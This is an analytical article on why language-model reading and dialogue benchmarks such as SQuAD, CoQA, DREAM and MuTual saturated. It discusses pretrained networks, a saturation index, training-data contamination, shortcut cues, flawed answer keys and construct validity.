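Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 72.4%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking at 62.3%. GPT-4o scored 35.8%. On questions about earlier events, GPT-4o fell from 55.1% after 8 turns to 12.8% after 32, while Gemini fell from 87.5% to 81.6%. Gemini's score on calculations dropped more, from 88.1% to 59.5%.

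Models also have more text to search in later turns, so length alone could explain this decline. Yang and colleagues therefore gave models the same commentary either in one message or over 20 turns. Most did worse with 20 turns, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance stayed about the same. When the task was to report the current score after each instalment, most models did better with more turns, because each update required less arithmetic. Some of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models were an exception, as they made early mistakes in the score and carried them through the game.

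## How fast the benchmarks saturated, and why

On six of the benchmarks in the table below, a system passed the human score between 7 and 32 months after the benchmark's release. On QuAC, DREAM and MuTual-plus, no fine-tuned system had done so by the end of 2022. The table gives the first score above the human one for those six, and the best score on the leaderboard or in published comparisons for the others.

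| Benchmark | Released | Best score at release | Human score | First passing score or closest approach | Months to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | June 2016 | 51.0 | 91.2 | 91.7, September 2018 | 27 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | 87.6, June 2019 | 14 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | May 2018 | 66.3 | 89.5 | 89.5, March 2019 | 10 |
| CoQA (F1) | August 2018 | 65.1 | 88.8 | 89.4, March 2019 | 7 |
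| QuAC (F1) | August 2018 | 60.1 | 81.1 | 76.3, August 2022 | Not passed |
| DREAM | February 2019 | 59.5 | 95.5 | 92.6, June 2022 | Not passed |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 89.9, December 2020 | 20 |
| MuTual | April 2020 | 71.3 | 93.8 | 93.9, December 2022 | 32 |
| MuTual-plus | April 2020 | 64.3 | 93.0 | 84.5, December 2022 | Not passed |
| MultiChallenge | January 2025 | 41.4 | None | 75.5, April 2026 | – |

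MT-Bench doesn't appear because it has neither a human score nor a dated series of scores. GPT-4 scored higher than the human annotators on DREAM in 2023, but that result covered only about 1,000 questions and wasn't on the leaderboard. The GLUE date, 6 June 2019, is when Microsoft says its MT-DNN system passed the human average. Nangia and Bowman's paper estimating that average describes the leaderboard as of 24 May, so MT-DNN beat the estimate soon after it was published.

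### The effect of BERT's release date

The waits in the last column are a poor guide to difficulty because they depend heavily on when each benchmark came out. SQuAD 1.1, GLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and CoQA appeared over 26 months, but systems passed all four human scores between 26 September 2018 and 6 June 2019. They passed the human scores on SQuAD 2.0 and CoQA nine days apart.

BERT joined the SQuAD leaderboard on 5 October 2018, near the start of that period. By then CoQA had been out for about six weeks and SQuAD 1.1 for more than two years. This difference in age accounts for most of the gap between the seven months models took to reach human scores on CoQA and the 27 months they took on SQuAD 1.1.

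Teams also moved their systems from one test to another. A Microsoft Research Asia entry called BERT + MMFT + ADA set a record on Stanford's SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard on 15 January 2019, and an entry with the same name set one on CoQA ten days later. On Reddy and colleagues' CoQA leaderboard, the system that passed the human score is listed as "Google SQuAD 2.0 + MMFT", so it apparently started from a network that Google had prepared for SQuAD 2.0.

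SuperGLUE took longer to saturate partly because its developers kept only tasks on which BERT did badly. But new pretrained networks didn't always exceed human scores even on tests that nobody had designed to be hard for them. On QuAC, teams tried many of the same networks as on CoQA without exceeding the human score.

### Where progress slowed

The date when a system passes people also depends on the last few points, and so on how good those people were. The time systems took to close four-fifths of the initial gap between their scores and human scores depends less on both. On DREAM, the gap at release was 36 points, so a system had to gain 28.8 points and reach 88.3%.

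| Benchmark | Months to close four-fifths of the gap | Months to pass the human score |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 5 | 7 |
| MuTual | 5 | 32 |
| SuperGLUE | 5 | 20 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 6 | 10 |
| DREAM | 8 | Not passed |
| GLUE | 13 | 14 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 13 | 27 |
| QuAC | Not reached (77% closed) | Not passed |
| MuTual-plus | Not reached (70% closed) | Not passed |

The figures for MuTual and SuperGLUE are approximate because they rely on the dates when researchers described or released the systems. Even so, the order is very different from the first table's. DREAM and MuTual look slow there, but progress on them was among the faster cases until systems came within a few points of the human scores. If DREAM's annotators had scored four points lower, a system on the leaderboard would have passed them in February 2020, after 13 months. If SQuAD 1.1's human score had come from the three trained readers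 who averaged 95.1% F1, systems would have taken at least 35 months to reach it instead of 27.

Scores on DREAM may also have risen slowly toward the end because few teams were trying. Sun and colleagues' leaderboard lists 14 entries after its launch day, spread over 40 months, with none between February 2020 and July 2021. CoQA's leaderboard has 44 entries over 21 months. With so few attempts, a record that stands for two years is weak evidence that scores on a test have reached their limit.

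On QuAC and MuTual-plus, however, systems stopped well short of human scores. Items for which every ordinary answer is wrong don't explain this gap on their own, because SQuAD 2.0 also includes them, and systems passed the human score there in ten months.

Models may have lagged behind humans on MuTual-plus because they had too few training examples in which the safe reply is the answer. Such examples should make up only about a quarter of its 7,088 training items, or some 1,800, whereas SQuAD 2.0 added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions. A shortage of examples doesn't explain the lag on QuAC, which has about 20,000 unanswerable questions. More likely causes there are the filter that raised the human score and the frequent changes of topic.

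### Counts across many benchmarks

A wider survey by Ott and colleagues, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), also found that saturation is common. According to Akhtar and colleagues, this survey and other earlier work noted that scores on popular benchmarks often rise quickly after release and then level off, as they did on DREAM. They add that the survey did not define saturation numerically or analyse its causes.

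In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models on 52 benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as saturated once any of these models reached 80%. By this rule, 27 of the 52 were saturated, including most of the reading tests. The three companies had adopted no new reading tests after 2023.

An 80% threshold is easy to apply but has little to do with a test's ceiling. A MuTual system at 80% would be almost 14 points below the experts, while on QuAC people score only 81.1%. So the count measures how many tests had become fairly easy for the best models, which is a weaker condition than saturation.

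Of the 25 unsaturated benchmarks, 15 came out in 2025, eight in 2024, and only two before 2023. Models were still below the 80% threshold on ten benchmarks from before 2025 and above it on at most 27, so at least 27% of these older benchmarks remained unsaturated. Deveci and Ataman's own figures therefore don't support their conclusion that models had passed the threshold on nearly all of them. The conclusion holds much better for benchmarks from before 2024, where the two exceptions both involve video.

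The companies' choices of which benchmarks to report also affect this pattern. Deveci and Ataman found that companies tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it, and replace it with new ones. A list of benchmarks from company announcements will therefore contain many recent, difficult tests, however long benchmarks typically last.

### A saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues use an index to measure saturation without a fixed threshold. It compares the spread of scores at the top of a leaderboard with the spread that chance could produce.

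Let s₁ be the best score and s₅ the fifth best, both as fractions, and let m be the number of questions used in the calculation. The standard error of the gap between them is

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m)

This is the usual formula for two independent scores. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

An R of 3 means that the gap is three times its standard error and very unlikely to be chance. An R near zero means that the five systems are practically tied. The last step turns R into a number between 0 and 1:

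index = exp(−R²)

When the top systems are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap between them grows, the index falls quickly towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues label an index below 0.01 "very low", below 0.3 "low", below 0.7 "moderate", below 0.9 "high", and 0.9 or above "very high".

By default, Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of n, the number of questions in the test, rather than to the expected n. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If m were n, the largest tests would have such small standard errors that almost any gap would give an index near zero.

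### DREAM under four settings

DREAM isn't among their benchmarks, but its leaderboard has everything the calculation needs. The top five scores are 92.6, 91.8, 91.6, 90.4 and 90.2, so the gap is 0.024. The test has 2,041 questions, and the square root of 2,041 is about 45.2. Then

SE = √((0.926 × 0.074 + 0.902 × 0.098) / 45.2) ≈ 0.059

R = 0.024 / 0.059 ≈ 0.41

index = exp(−0.41²) ≈ 0.85

The label is "high". But with the same scores and all 2,041 questions, the standard error is only 0.0088, R is 2.74, and the index is about 0.0006, which is "very low".

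The default treats DREAM as if it had 45 questions. On the real test, the best system answered about 49 more questions correctly than the fifth. On 45 questions, the same gap would be about one question, which could easily be luck. Under the default, DREAM's index would fall to "very low" only if the fifth system were about 16 points behind the best. With the full number of questions, a gap of two points would be enough.

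The gap also depends on how many systems the index includes. When Akhtar and colleagues used the top three instead of the top five, the gap for DREAM narrowed from 2.4 points to 1.0.

| Number of questions used | Top five systems | Top three systems |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 2,041 | 0.85 (high) | 0.97 (very high) |
| All 2,041 | 0.0006 (very low) | 0.25 (low) |

Using the full n also causes a problem, because the formula exp(−R²) is very strict. By the usual statistical rule, which Akhtar and colleagues also use in their definition, two systems are indistinguishable if R is below 1.96. Yet at 1.96, the index is only 0.02, which counts as "low".

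MuTual's five best published scores run from 93.9% to 91.5%, the same 2.4-point gap as on DREAM, but the test has only 886 questions. With n set to all 886, R is 1.94 and the index is 0.02. MuTual would therefore count as having low saturation, even though its top systems are only just statistically indistinguishable.

To get the label "high", R has to be below about 0.6. This strict cutoff makes the label harder to get, while the square root makes it easier. For a test of roughly 100 questions, the two effects almost cancel out, and the default label "high" covers gaps of up to about 1.9 ordinary standard errors, close to the usual 1.96. On a test the size of DREAM, it covers gaps of up to four standard errors, and a gap that large is almost certainly real. The default index therefore overstates how much large tests have lost their ability to rank systems.

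Akhtar and colleagues checked how much such choices affected their own results. When they switched from the square root of n to n itself, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) kept the same label. When they used three systems instead of five, 29 kept the same label. They write that most changes were between neighbouring labels, but DREAM would move by three labels.

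The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated. Any count of saturated benchmarks based on it also depends heavily on the settings.

### The results for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues looked for benchmarks in 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and in widely cited papers. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring and reasonably current results, then added some to cover features such as other languages. The final 60 include GLUE, SuperGLUE, SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and RACE, but not CoQA or MuTual.

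With the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had a high or very high index, 14 of them very high. A high index often means that the top models are tied, not that they have solved the task, because the index uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a test whose developers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99, although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe that case as stagnation, but it still falls in the "very high" group.

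Older benchmarks were saturated slightly more often, but the trend was not statistically significant. The share saturated was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. However, age had one of the most consistent effects in a regression that also included test size, popularity, format and other properties. The regression fits the data closely, but with so many properties it could fit these 60 benchmarks well even if the pattern didn't hold for others.

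The selection of benchmarks could also hide part of the effect of age. A test that nobody uses any more has no recent scores, so it is likely to drop out of the sample. DREAM, whose leaderboard had its last entry in June 2022, is typical of the tests that would be excluded. If researchers tend to abandon saturated tests, the old tests left in the sample are unusually resistant to saturation.

Keeping test answers secret did not visibly protect benchmarks from saturation, but the comparison is very weak because the study counts 56 benchmarks as public and only four as private. If two of those four were saturated, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The grouping is also doubtful. GLUE, SuperGLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC all keep their test answers secret, as does FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished maths problems. All five are in the sample,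 so the study must count at least one of them as public.

The dated leaderboards are better evidence on this point. SQuAD, CoQA, SuperGLUE and MuTual all kept their test answers secret, which prevents models from memorising them, but systems still improved enough to pass the human score on each within three years. DREAM's answers have been public since 2019, yet its fine-tuned systems never passed the annotators' score.

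Larger tests had lower indices, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests as one way to keep a benchmark useful. The advice is sound, but the result is partly due to the formula, which includes the number of questions. With DREAM's scores, a test of 500 questions would have an index of 0.92 and a test of 50,000 would have 0.44. Larger tests would therefore tend to get lower indices even if scores converged equally fast on tests of every size.

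At comparable ages, benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than those written by crowdworkers. Models took longer to reach human scores on DREAM and MuTual, which come from exams written by professionals, than on CoQA and SQuAD 2.0. But the human scores on DREAM and MuTual also came from more careful readers, and crowdworkers wrote QuAC, where no system on the leaderboard has passed the human score. These few cases don't show whether good questions or demanding human scores delayed saturation.

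Two other common remedies had no clear effect. Tests that require a written answer were saturated about as often as multiple-choice tests of similar age. Multilingual tests were saturated less often than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

### The questions that still separate systems

Scores bunch together near the top because most questions stop distinguishing between systems. Esposito and Zhang put this into a simple model. If θ is a question's difficulty, c the ability of the best systems, and z the degree to which the question has leaked into training data or become predictable, its power to separate those systems is

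φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

The function φ is largest when its input is zero, which happens when a question is about as hard as the best systems can manage. Every system gets the same result on questions that are far too easy or far too hard. As systems improve, c rises, and more of a fixed test becomes too easy.

On DREAM, the best system on the leaderboard missed about 151 questions and the fifth-best missed about 200. Both systems therefore answered at least 1,690 of the 2,041 questions correctly, and those questions did not affect which of the two ranked higher.

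Esposito and Zhang argue that the useful information ends up in the hardest questions, and that only scarce, expensive experts can write replacements. The reading tests cast doubt on this, partly because some of the hardest questions are flawed. As scores approach the ceiling, flawed questions make up a growing share of those that still separate systems. DREAM's ceiling of 98.6% implies about 29 flawed questions in the test set, which could account for up to a fifth of the best leaderboard system's errors, but over 40% of the errors of a system scoring 96.7%.

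Harder tests have also been cheap to make. Crowdworkers wrote the questions that made SQuAD 2.0 much harder than SQuAD 1.1, and for MuTual-plus, Cui and colleagues only had to replace one candidate reply in each item. In both cases, finding something that existing systems did badly mattered more than rare expertise. This may be less true of tests for the models of 2026, which have fewer obvious weaknesses.

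### What the cases support as causes

Better pretrained networks explain most of the rise. Systems passed human scores on several tests of very different ages within months of BERT's release, which would be a strange coincidence if repeated use of each test were the main cause. On DREAM, changing only the pretrained network raised the score from 55.5% to 88.5%, and everything else that teams added raised the top leaderboard score to 92.6%.

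Additional training data had a smaller effect, mainly on tests with few training questions of their own. It added a few points on DREAM but almost nothing on SQuAD 1.1. Still, a few points can determine when a system passes the human score. The first systems to do so on GLUE and CoQA both used multi-task training, and each led by less than a point.

Weak first baselines made several benchmarks look harder than they were and later progress look faster than it was. MuTual's developers used the smaller version of RoBERTa, and SQuAD's first serious baseline was a logistic regression. DREAM came out four months after BERT, but the best system in its paper used the older GPT. Within three months, BERT raised the score by seven points, which required no new technology. On CoQA, the record rose by ten points in the first seven weeks, before any BERT system entered.

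Akhtar and colleagues suggest another cause, that years of optimisation against the same questions push scores together. This can affect which team passes the human score first, and when. The first nlnet ensemble on SQuAD 1.1 missed the human F1 score by 0.02 points on 9 September 2018, and the team's next ensemble passed it 17 days later. On SQuAD 2.0, the record rose from 89.1% to 89.3% and then to 89.5% in 15 days of March 2019, just enough to pass the human score. With many teams submitting, one will eventually get a lucky score.

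Luck with a particular test set can explain a gain of a fraction of a point, but not one of 20 or 40 points. SQuAD systems kept almost all of their gains when Miller and colleagues tested them on new Wikipedia questions. Nobody seems to have repeated that experiment for DREAM or MuTual, where the tests are smaller and the leading systems' scores are closer together.

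## What a score near the human level shows about ability

In 2023, GPT-4 scored two points higher on DREAM than two careful human readers had. This shows that GPT-4 understands everyday conversation as well as they do only if several assumptions hold. GPT-4 must have worked out its answers from the dialogues instead of remembering them or using clues in the answer options. The answer key must be right and the human score fair, which critics dispute for SuperGLUE. The questions must also be a reasonable sample of what people mean by understanding a conversation.

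Esposito and Zhang treat a benchmark score as true ability plus a systematic bias plus random noise. If human scores work the same way, then

model score − human score = difference in ability + difference in bias + noise

A longer test reduces the noise in the scores but not the bias. Memorised questions raise a model's score without improving its reading ability, and hurried annotators lower the human score. Bias can also lower the model's score, for example when it gives a good answer that the answer key doesn't include.

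### Test material in the training data

GPT-4 may have memorized some of DREAM's answers, since they are public. How often test material appears in models' training data is a separate question from how much it raises their scores.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched large collections of web text for test items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counted it as contaminated if at least 80% of the strings appeared in the collection. In a 17-terabyte collection made for training language models, 40.1% of 1,000 sampled SQuAD items and 18.4% of 500 CoQA items were contaminated by this measure.

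These figures are less serious than they seem because, for reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passages, not the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which many websites copy, and a model that has seen a passage before still has to answer the question. The share found also depends heavily on which collection is searched. For SQuAD, it was 2.7% in one web crawl from early 2025 and 33.0% in another.

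*HRM-Text* (2026), which introduces a language model with about a billion parameters, reports how overlap with the training data affected the model's score on the reading test DROP. The model scored 82.3 on the whole test and 81.1 on the 5,904 questions that had almost no overlap. Contamination may explain the 1.2-point difference, or the overlapping questions may be easier. A search for longer matching sequences found no significant effect. Larger models might remember more of their training data.

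Reworded copies of test questions are harder to find. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many of them in the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, although its developers had tried to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on reworded questions raised accuracy on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, by up to 22 points. Scores on a control benchmark stayed flat, so the models had improved on MuSR but not more widely. Because the experiment added duplicates on purpose, the 22-point gain doesn't measure how much contamination inflates any published score.

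Another approach is to compare old and new texts. *LongSocialBench* (2026) tests 18 models on online discussions, including Stack Exchange threads from 2008 to 2018 and Hacker News threads from early 2026. Models had no systematic advantage on the older threads, which they were more likely to have seen in training. But the two websites may differ in difficulty, which could hide an effect of memory.

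No study seems to have measured the effect on DREAM or RACE. The closest evidence comes from other exams. *None of the Others* (2025) replaced the correct option in each question, so that a model had to reject all the remaining options. Scores fell more on MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, than on a private Spanish set, and more in each exam's original language than in translation. Both results suggest that models recognised some of the public questions.

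### Answering without the nouns

A model can also score well on questions it has never seen by using clues in their wording. In MultiNLI, one of GLUE's tasks, a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers often used words such as "not" and "never" when writing the contradictions. A simple program given only the second sentence gets 54.3% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

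Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on such items after deleting all the nouns. They calculated how much of a system's lead over chance survived:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance)

The largest version of Olmo 3 tested scored 89.3% on normal MultiNLI items and had an R of 70, so it still got about 72% right when all nouns were removed. On ANLI, a similar test whose annotators had to write sentences that fooled strong models, its R was only 19. Every system that answered directly had a higher R on MultiNLI (36 to 72) than on ANLI (14 to 29). Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, had similar R values on both, but it was tested on only 400 items from each.

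To test whether the models had memorised MultiNLI or used its clues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some items imitated MultiNLI's style and others avoided its known clues. With nouns removed, all eight models did better on the imitations, with an R of 50 to 75 compared with 37 to 57 on the other items. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", all seven models tested this way did better on the items that avoided the clues. Because the items were new to every model, memorisation can't explain this pattern.

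In the same experiment, the models scored 93% to 98% on the items without clues when the nouns were left in place. They could draw the inference when they had to, but a MultiNLI score alone couldn't show it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score "neither confirms nor refutes understanding". Their new items are easier than MultiNLI's, and only one volunteer checked the answer in most cases, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast between the two styles.

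Models can also answer from knowledge instead of reading. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also used BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions with passages of evidence. Without the passages, models kept 64% to 89% of their lead over chance, probably because they already knew the answers. The same could happen on SQuAD, which asks about facts in Wikipedia. DREAM and MuTual are less exposed because general knowledge doesn't reveal details about fictional people, such as the date of a character's birthday. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) addresses this by asking each question with and without its passage and counting the gain from reading.

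### Cleaning the answer keys

If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong and the best models score 95%, their remaining mistakes might all come from errors in the key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this on 15 older benchmarks. They gave a sample of questions to several strong models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the key where only the key was wrong, and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise flawed.

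The table shows the results of 24 models available in January 2025 on three reading tests. HotpotQA's questions require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

| | HotpotQA | SQuAD 2.0 | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions sampled | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Removed as flawed | 66 | 86 | 41 |
| Kept with a corrected answer | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Questions left | 184 | 164 | 209 |
| Share of model errors due to the test | 91% | 82% | 77% |
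| Average errors per model after cleaning | 2.3 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Fewest errors by any model | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The average model seemed to get 78% of the original SQuAD 2.0 questions right, but it got 94% of the cleaned ones right. A general-purpose model's low score on this benchmark can therefore be very misleading.

Many of the questions removed from SQuAD 2.0 have several acceptable answers, and others make little sense, so their removal doesn't show that a third of the dataset's answers are incorrect. One reads, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", because a crowdworker changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing question. The answer key labels it unanswerable, which is right in a way, since the passage doesn't answer it. Systems fine-tuned on thousands of such questions can learn that they are expected to abstain, which may have helped them pass the human score.

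The cleaning method doesn't catch a flawed question if every model's answer happens to match the key. It also removes only questions where some model's answer differed from the key, so the cleaned tests may be slightly easier than perfectly written ones would be.

Even so, every model made real errors on SQuAD 2.0, and the best two, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, missed three questions. On DROP, OpenAI's o1 made no errors on 209 questions at its highest reasoning setting, which is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.4%.

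Three models named the first event more than 85% of the time when asked which of two events happened second. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly stated that the Russians blocked Azov before the Treaty of Constantinople, then gave the blocking as its answer. A person who had worked out the order would rarely do this. Such questions are too rare on most tests for these errors to lower a model's score noticeably.

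New benchmarks also have faulty answer keys. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a very difficult 2025 test of expert knowledge. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

### Small changes that alter the answer

In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets to test whether a system's correct answers depend on the right details. Experts make small changes to an existing test item, usually enough to change the correct answer, and check whether the system's answer changes too. Jin and colleagues had done something similar on DREAM. When they changed the price of car insurance by a dollar, their system no longer found the total.

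Contrast sets are also useful against contamination. *Hubble* (2025) trained models on text containing planted test items. The models did better on those items, but not on near-identical items with a different answer.

Remembering a test question can even make a model worse at an altered version of it. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on well-known riddles and on altered versions whose original answer no longer applied. When a model's memory of a riddle was one standard deviation stronger, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. On a test that contains only the originals, models with stronger memories of the riddles would look like better reasoners.

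### Whether a test measures what its name promises

If a model has seen none of the questions, uses no unintended clues and is graded against an answer key without errors, its score is good evidence that it can answer questions of that kind. Whether this amounts to "reading comprehension" or "dialogue reasoning" depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure.

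In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are rough because two reviewers of the same paper often disagreed. Most of the papers are recent, so the percentages may not hold for older tests such as SQuAD.

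Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks used human exams or other existing material, as DREAM, RACE and MuTual do. Exams work for people partly because human abilities tend to go together, so an examiner can test a skill with a single question. Jin and colleagues' system shows that a model's abilities don't have to go together. Bean and colleagues give a similar example from AIME, a maths contest that bars calculators. Its questions have convenient numbers, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model handles large ones.

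Psychologists check construct validity by comparing tests with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two usual criteria. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

Reading tests show some convergent validity. Deveci and Ataman found that models which improved on one benchmark generally improved on others of the same type. But newer models are better at almost everything, so this is weak evidence that the tests measure the same specific ability. There are also large exceptions, such as the systems that outscored people on CoQA but not on QuAC, and GPT-3.5-turbo, which did far better on DREAM than on MuTual.

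A narrower claim about a model's ability needs less support. In 2019, XLNet could probably answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs as accurately as a careful reader, but it did not read as well as a person, since it did far worse than people on Amazon reviews.

### The case for mastery

Despite the objections so far, a score near the human level can still be evidence of ability. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is valid, its saturation means that models have solved the task. People also miss questions, use shortcuts and lose points to distractor sentences, so a model doesn't have to be perfect to match them.

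The evidence from new material is especially strong. SQuAD systems kept almost all of their gains on newly written Wikipedia questions, and the models of 2026 scored above 90% on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new items even without the usual clues. Most of the apparent errors on the reading tests disappeared after Vendrow and colleagues cleaned the tests. If memory, clues and wrong answer keys each explain only part of the results, the simplest explanation for the rest is that the models became better at reading.

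Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, add that models become stable on a task as they master it. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They presented every question in 24 ways, using changes such as paraphrasing it, varying the number of worked examples or adding random characters. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

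Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On IMDB, an easy test of whether film reviews are positive, models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer to all 24 versions of 81% to 94% of the questions. High accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this consistency, since a model with 96% accuracy that made its errors at random would get all 24 versions right on only 38% (0.96²⁴) of the questions.

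Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in robustness. In Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' results for BoolQ, one of SuperGLUE's reading tasks, two OpenAI models differed by only one point in accuracy, but the larger one was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. With 100 questions, that gap is too large to be chance. The team suggests that researchers could spend less effort on measuring robustness, because it will improve along with performance, but the BoolQ results are a reason for caution.

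The experiment also tests only light changes that keep the meaning intact, and it counts a model as robust even if the model gives the same wrong answer 24 times. It therefore addresses the concern that a model depends on exact wording, but not the concern that it ignores details that matter, which contrast sets are designed to test.

People have not kept their lead for long even on tests designed to show it. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions about everyday situations, has a human score of 83.7%, based on nine people. Its developers used to state on its website that this score was higher than every model's, including Claude Fable's 81.9%, but they have since crossed out that claim.

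### 97% once, 86% every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looks for the mistakes that a high average can hide. It contains 544 questions that are easy for most people, arranged in groups of four close variants. Some questions are text only and others include images. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

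The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on single tries. A stricter measure gives credit for a group of question variants only if the model answers all of them correctly and consistently across repeated tries. On that measure, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they could do the tasks but didn't do them every time.

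Some of the drop is expected, because any imperfect score falls when many answers all have to be right. If a group requires 16 correct answers, four tries at each of four questions, a model that is 97% accurate and errs at random would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, at 86%, so the errors are concentrated in a minority of the groups.

These results are very close to those on IMDB, where models were about 96% accurate and consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues consider models with such figures stable because they compare the figures with random errors, while Kelly and colleagues consider them unreliable because they compare the figures with perfect consistency. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on the use. Someone who reads every answer can tolerate an occasional error, but the same error rate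 will produce many errors in a program that processes thousands of documents unattended.

*Humanity's First Exam* is weak evidence about reading. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual perception than on text. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so models fail more often on this test than on easy tasks in general. To compare the models' consistency with people's, researchers would have to give the same people all the variants several times, since people make slips too and get bored.

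### What a saturated benchmark is still good for

A saturated benchmark can still show that a newer model is worse than an older one at some tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, missed 35 of the 164 cleaned SQuAD 2.0 questions in Vendrow and colleagues' test, while the older o1-mini missed nine. On DROP, each missed three. A developer who had dropped the old tests and ran only difficult maths tests would not have noticed the problem.

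Old tests also remain difficult for small models. The developers of HRM-Text still used DROP in 2026 to test their billion-parameter model. In Vendrow and colleagues' results, Mistral Small made 25 errors on the cleaned DROP questions, compared with zero to six for the best models. DROP can still rank small models, and researchers can use it to compare training methods with little compute.

A low score is more informative than a high one. Memorised questions and clues in the options mostly raise scores, so a model that does badly despite them probably has a real weakness, unless the cause is its answer format or errors in the answer key. The BoolQ results show that correcting the answer key and requiring consistent answers can make an old test useful again, even for strong models.

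Among the best systems, a gain of half a point on a saturated benchmark may come from chance, a closer fit to the answer key, or a few memorized questions. Passing the human score again on such a test is almost no new evidence of ability, because weaker systems did so years earlier. It also does little to help developers judge whether a new model handles long conversations better than the previous one. For that, they need a test such as MultiChallenge.
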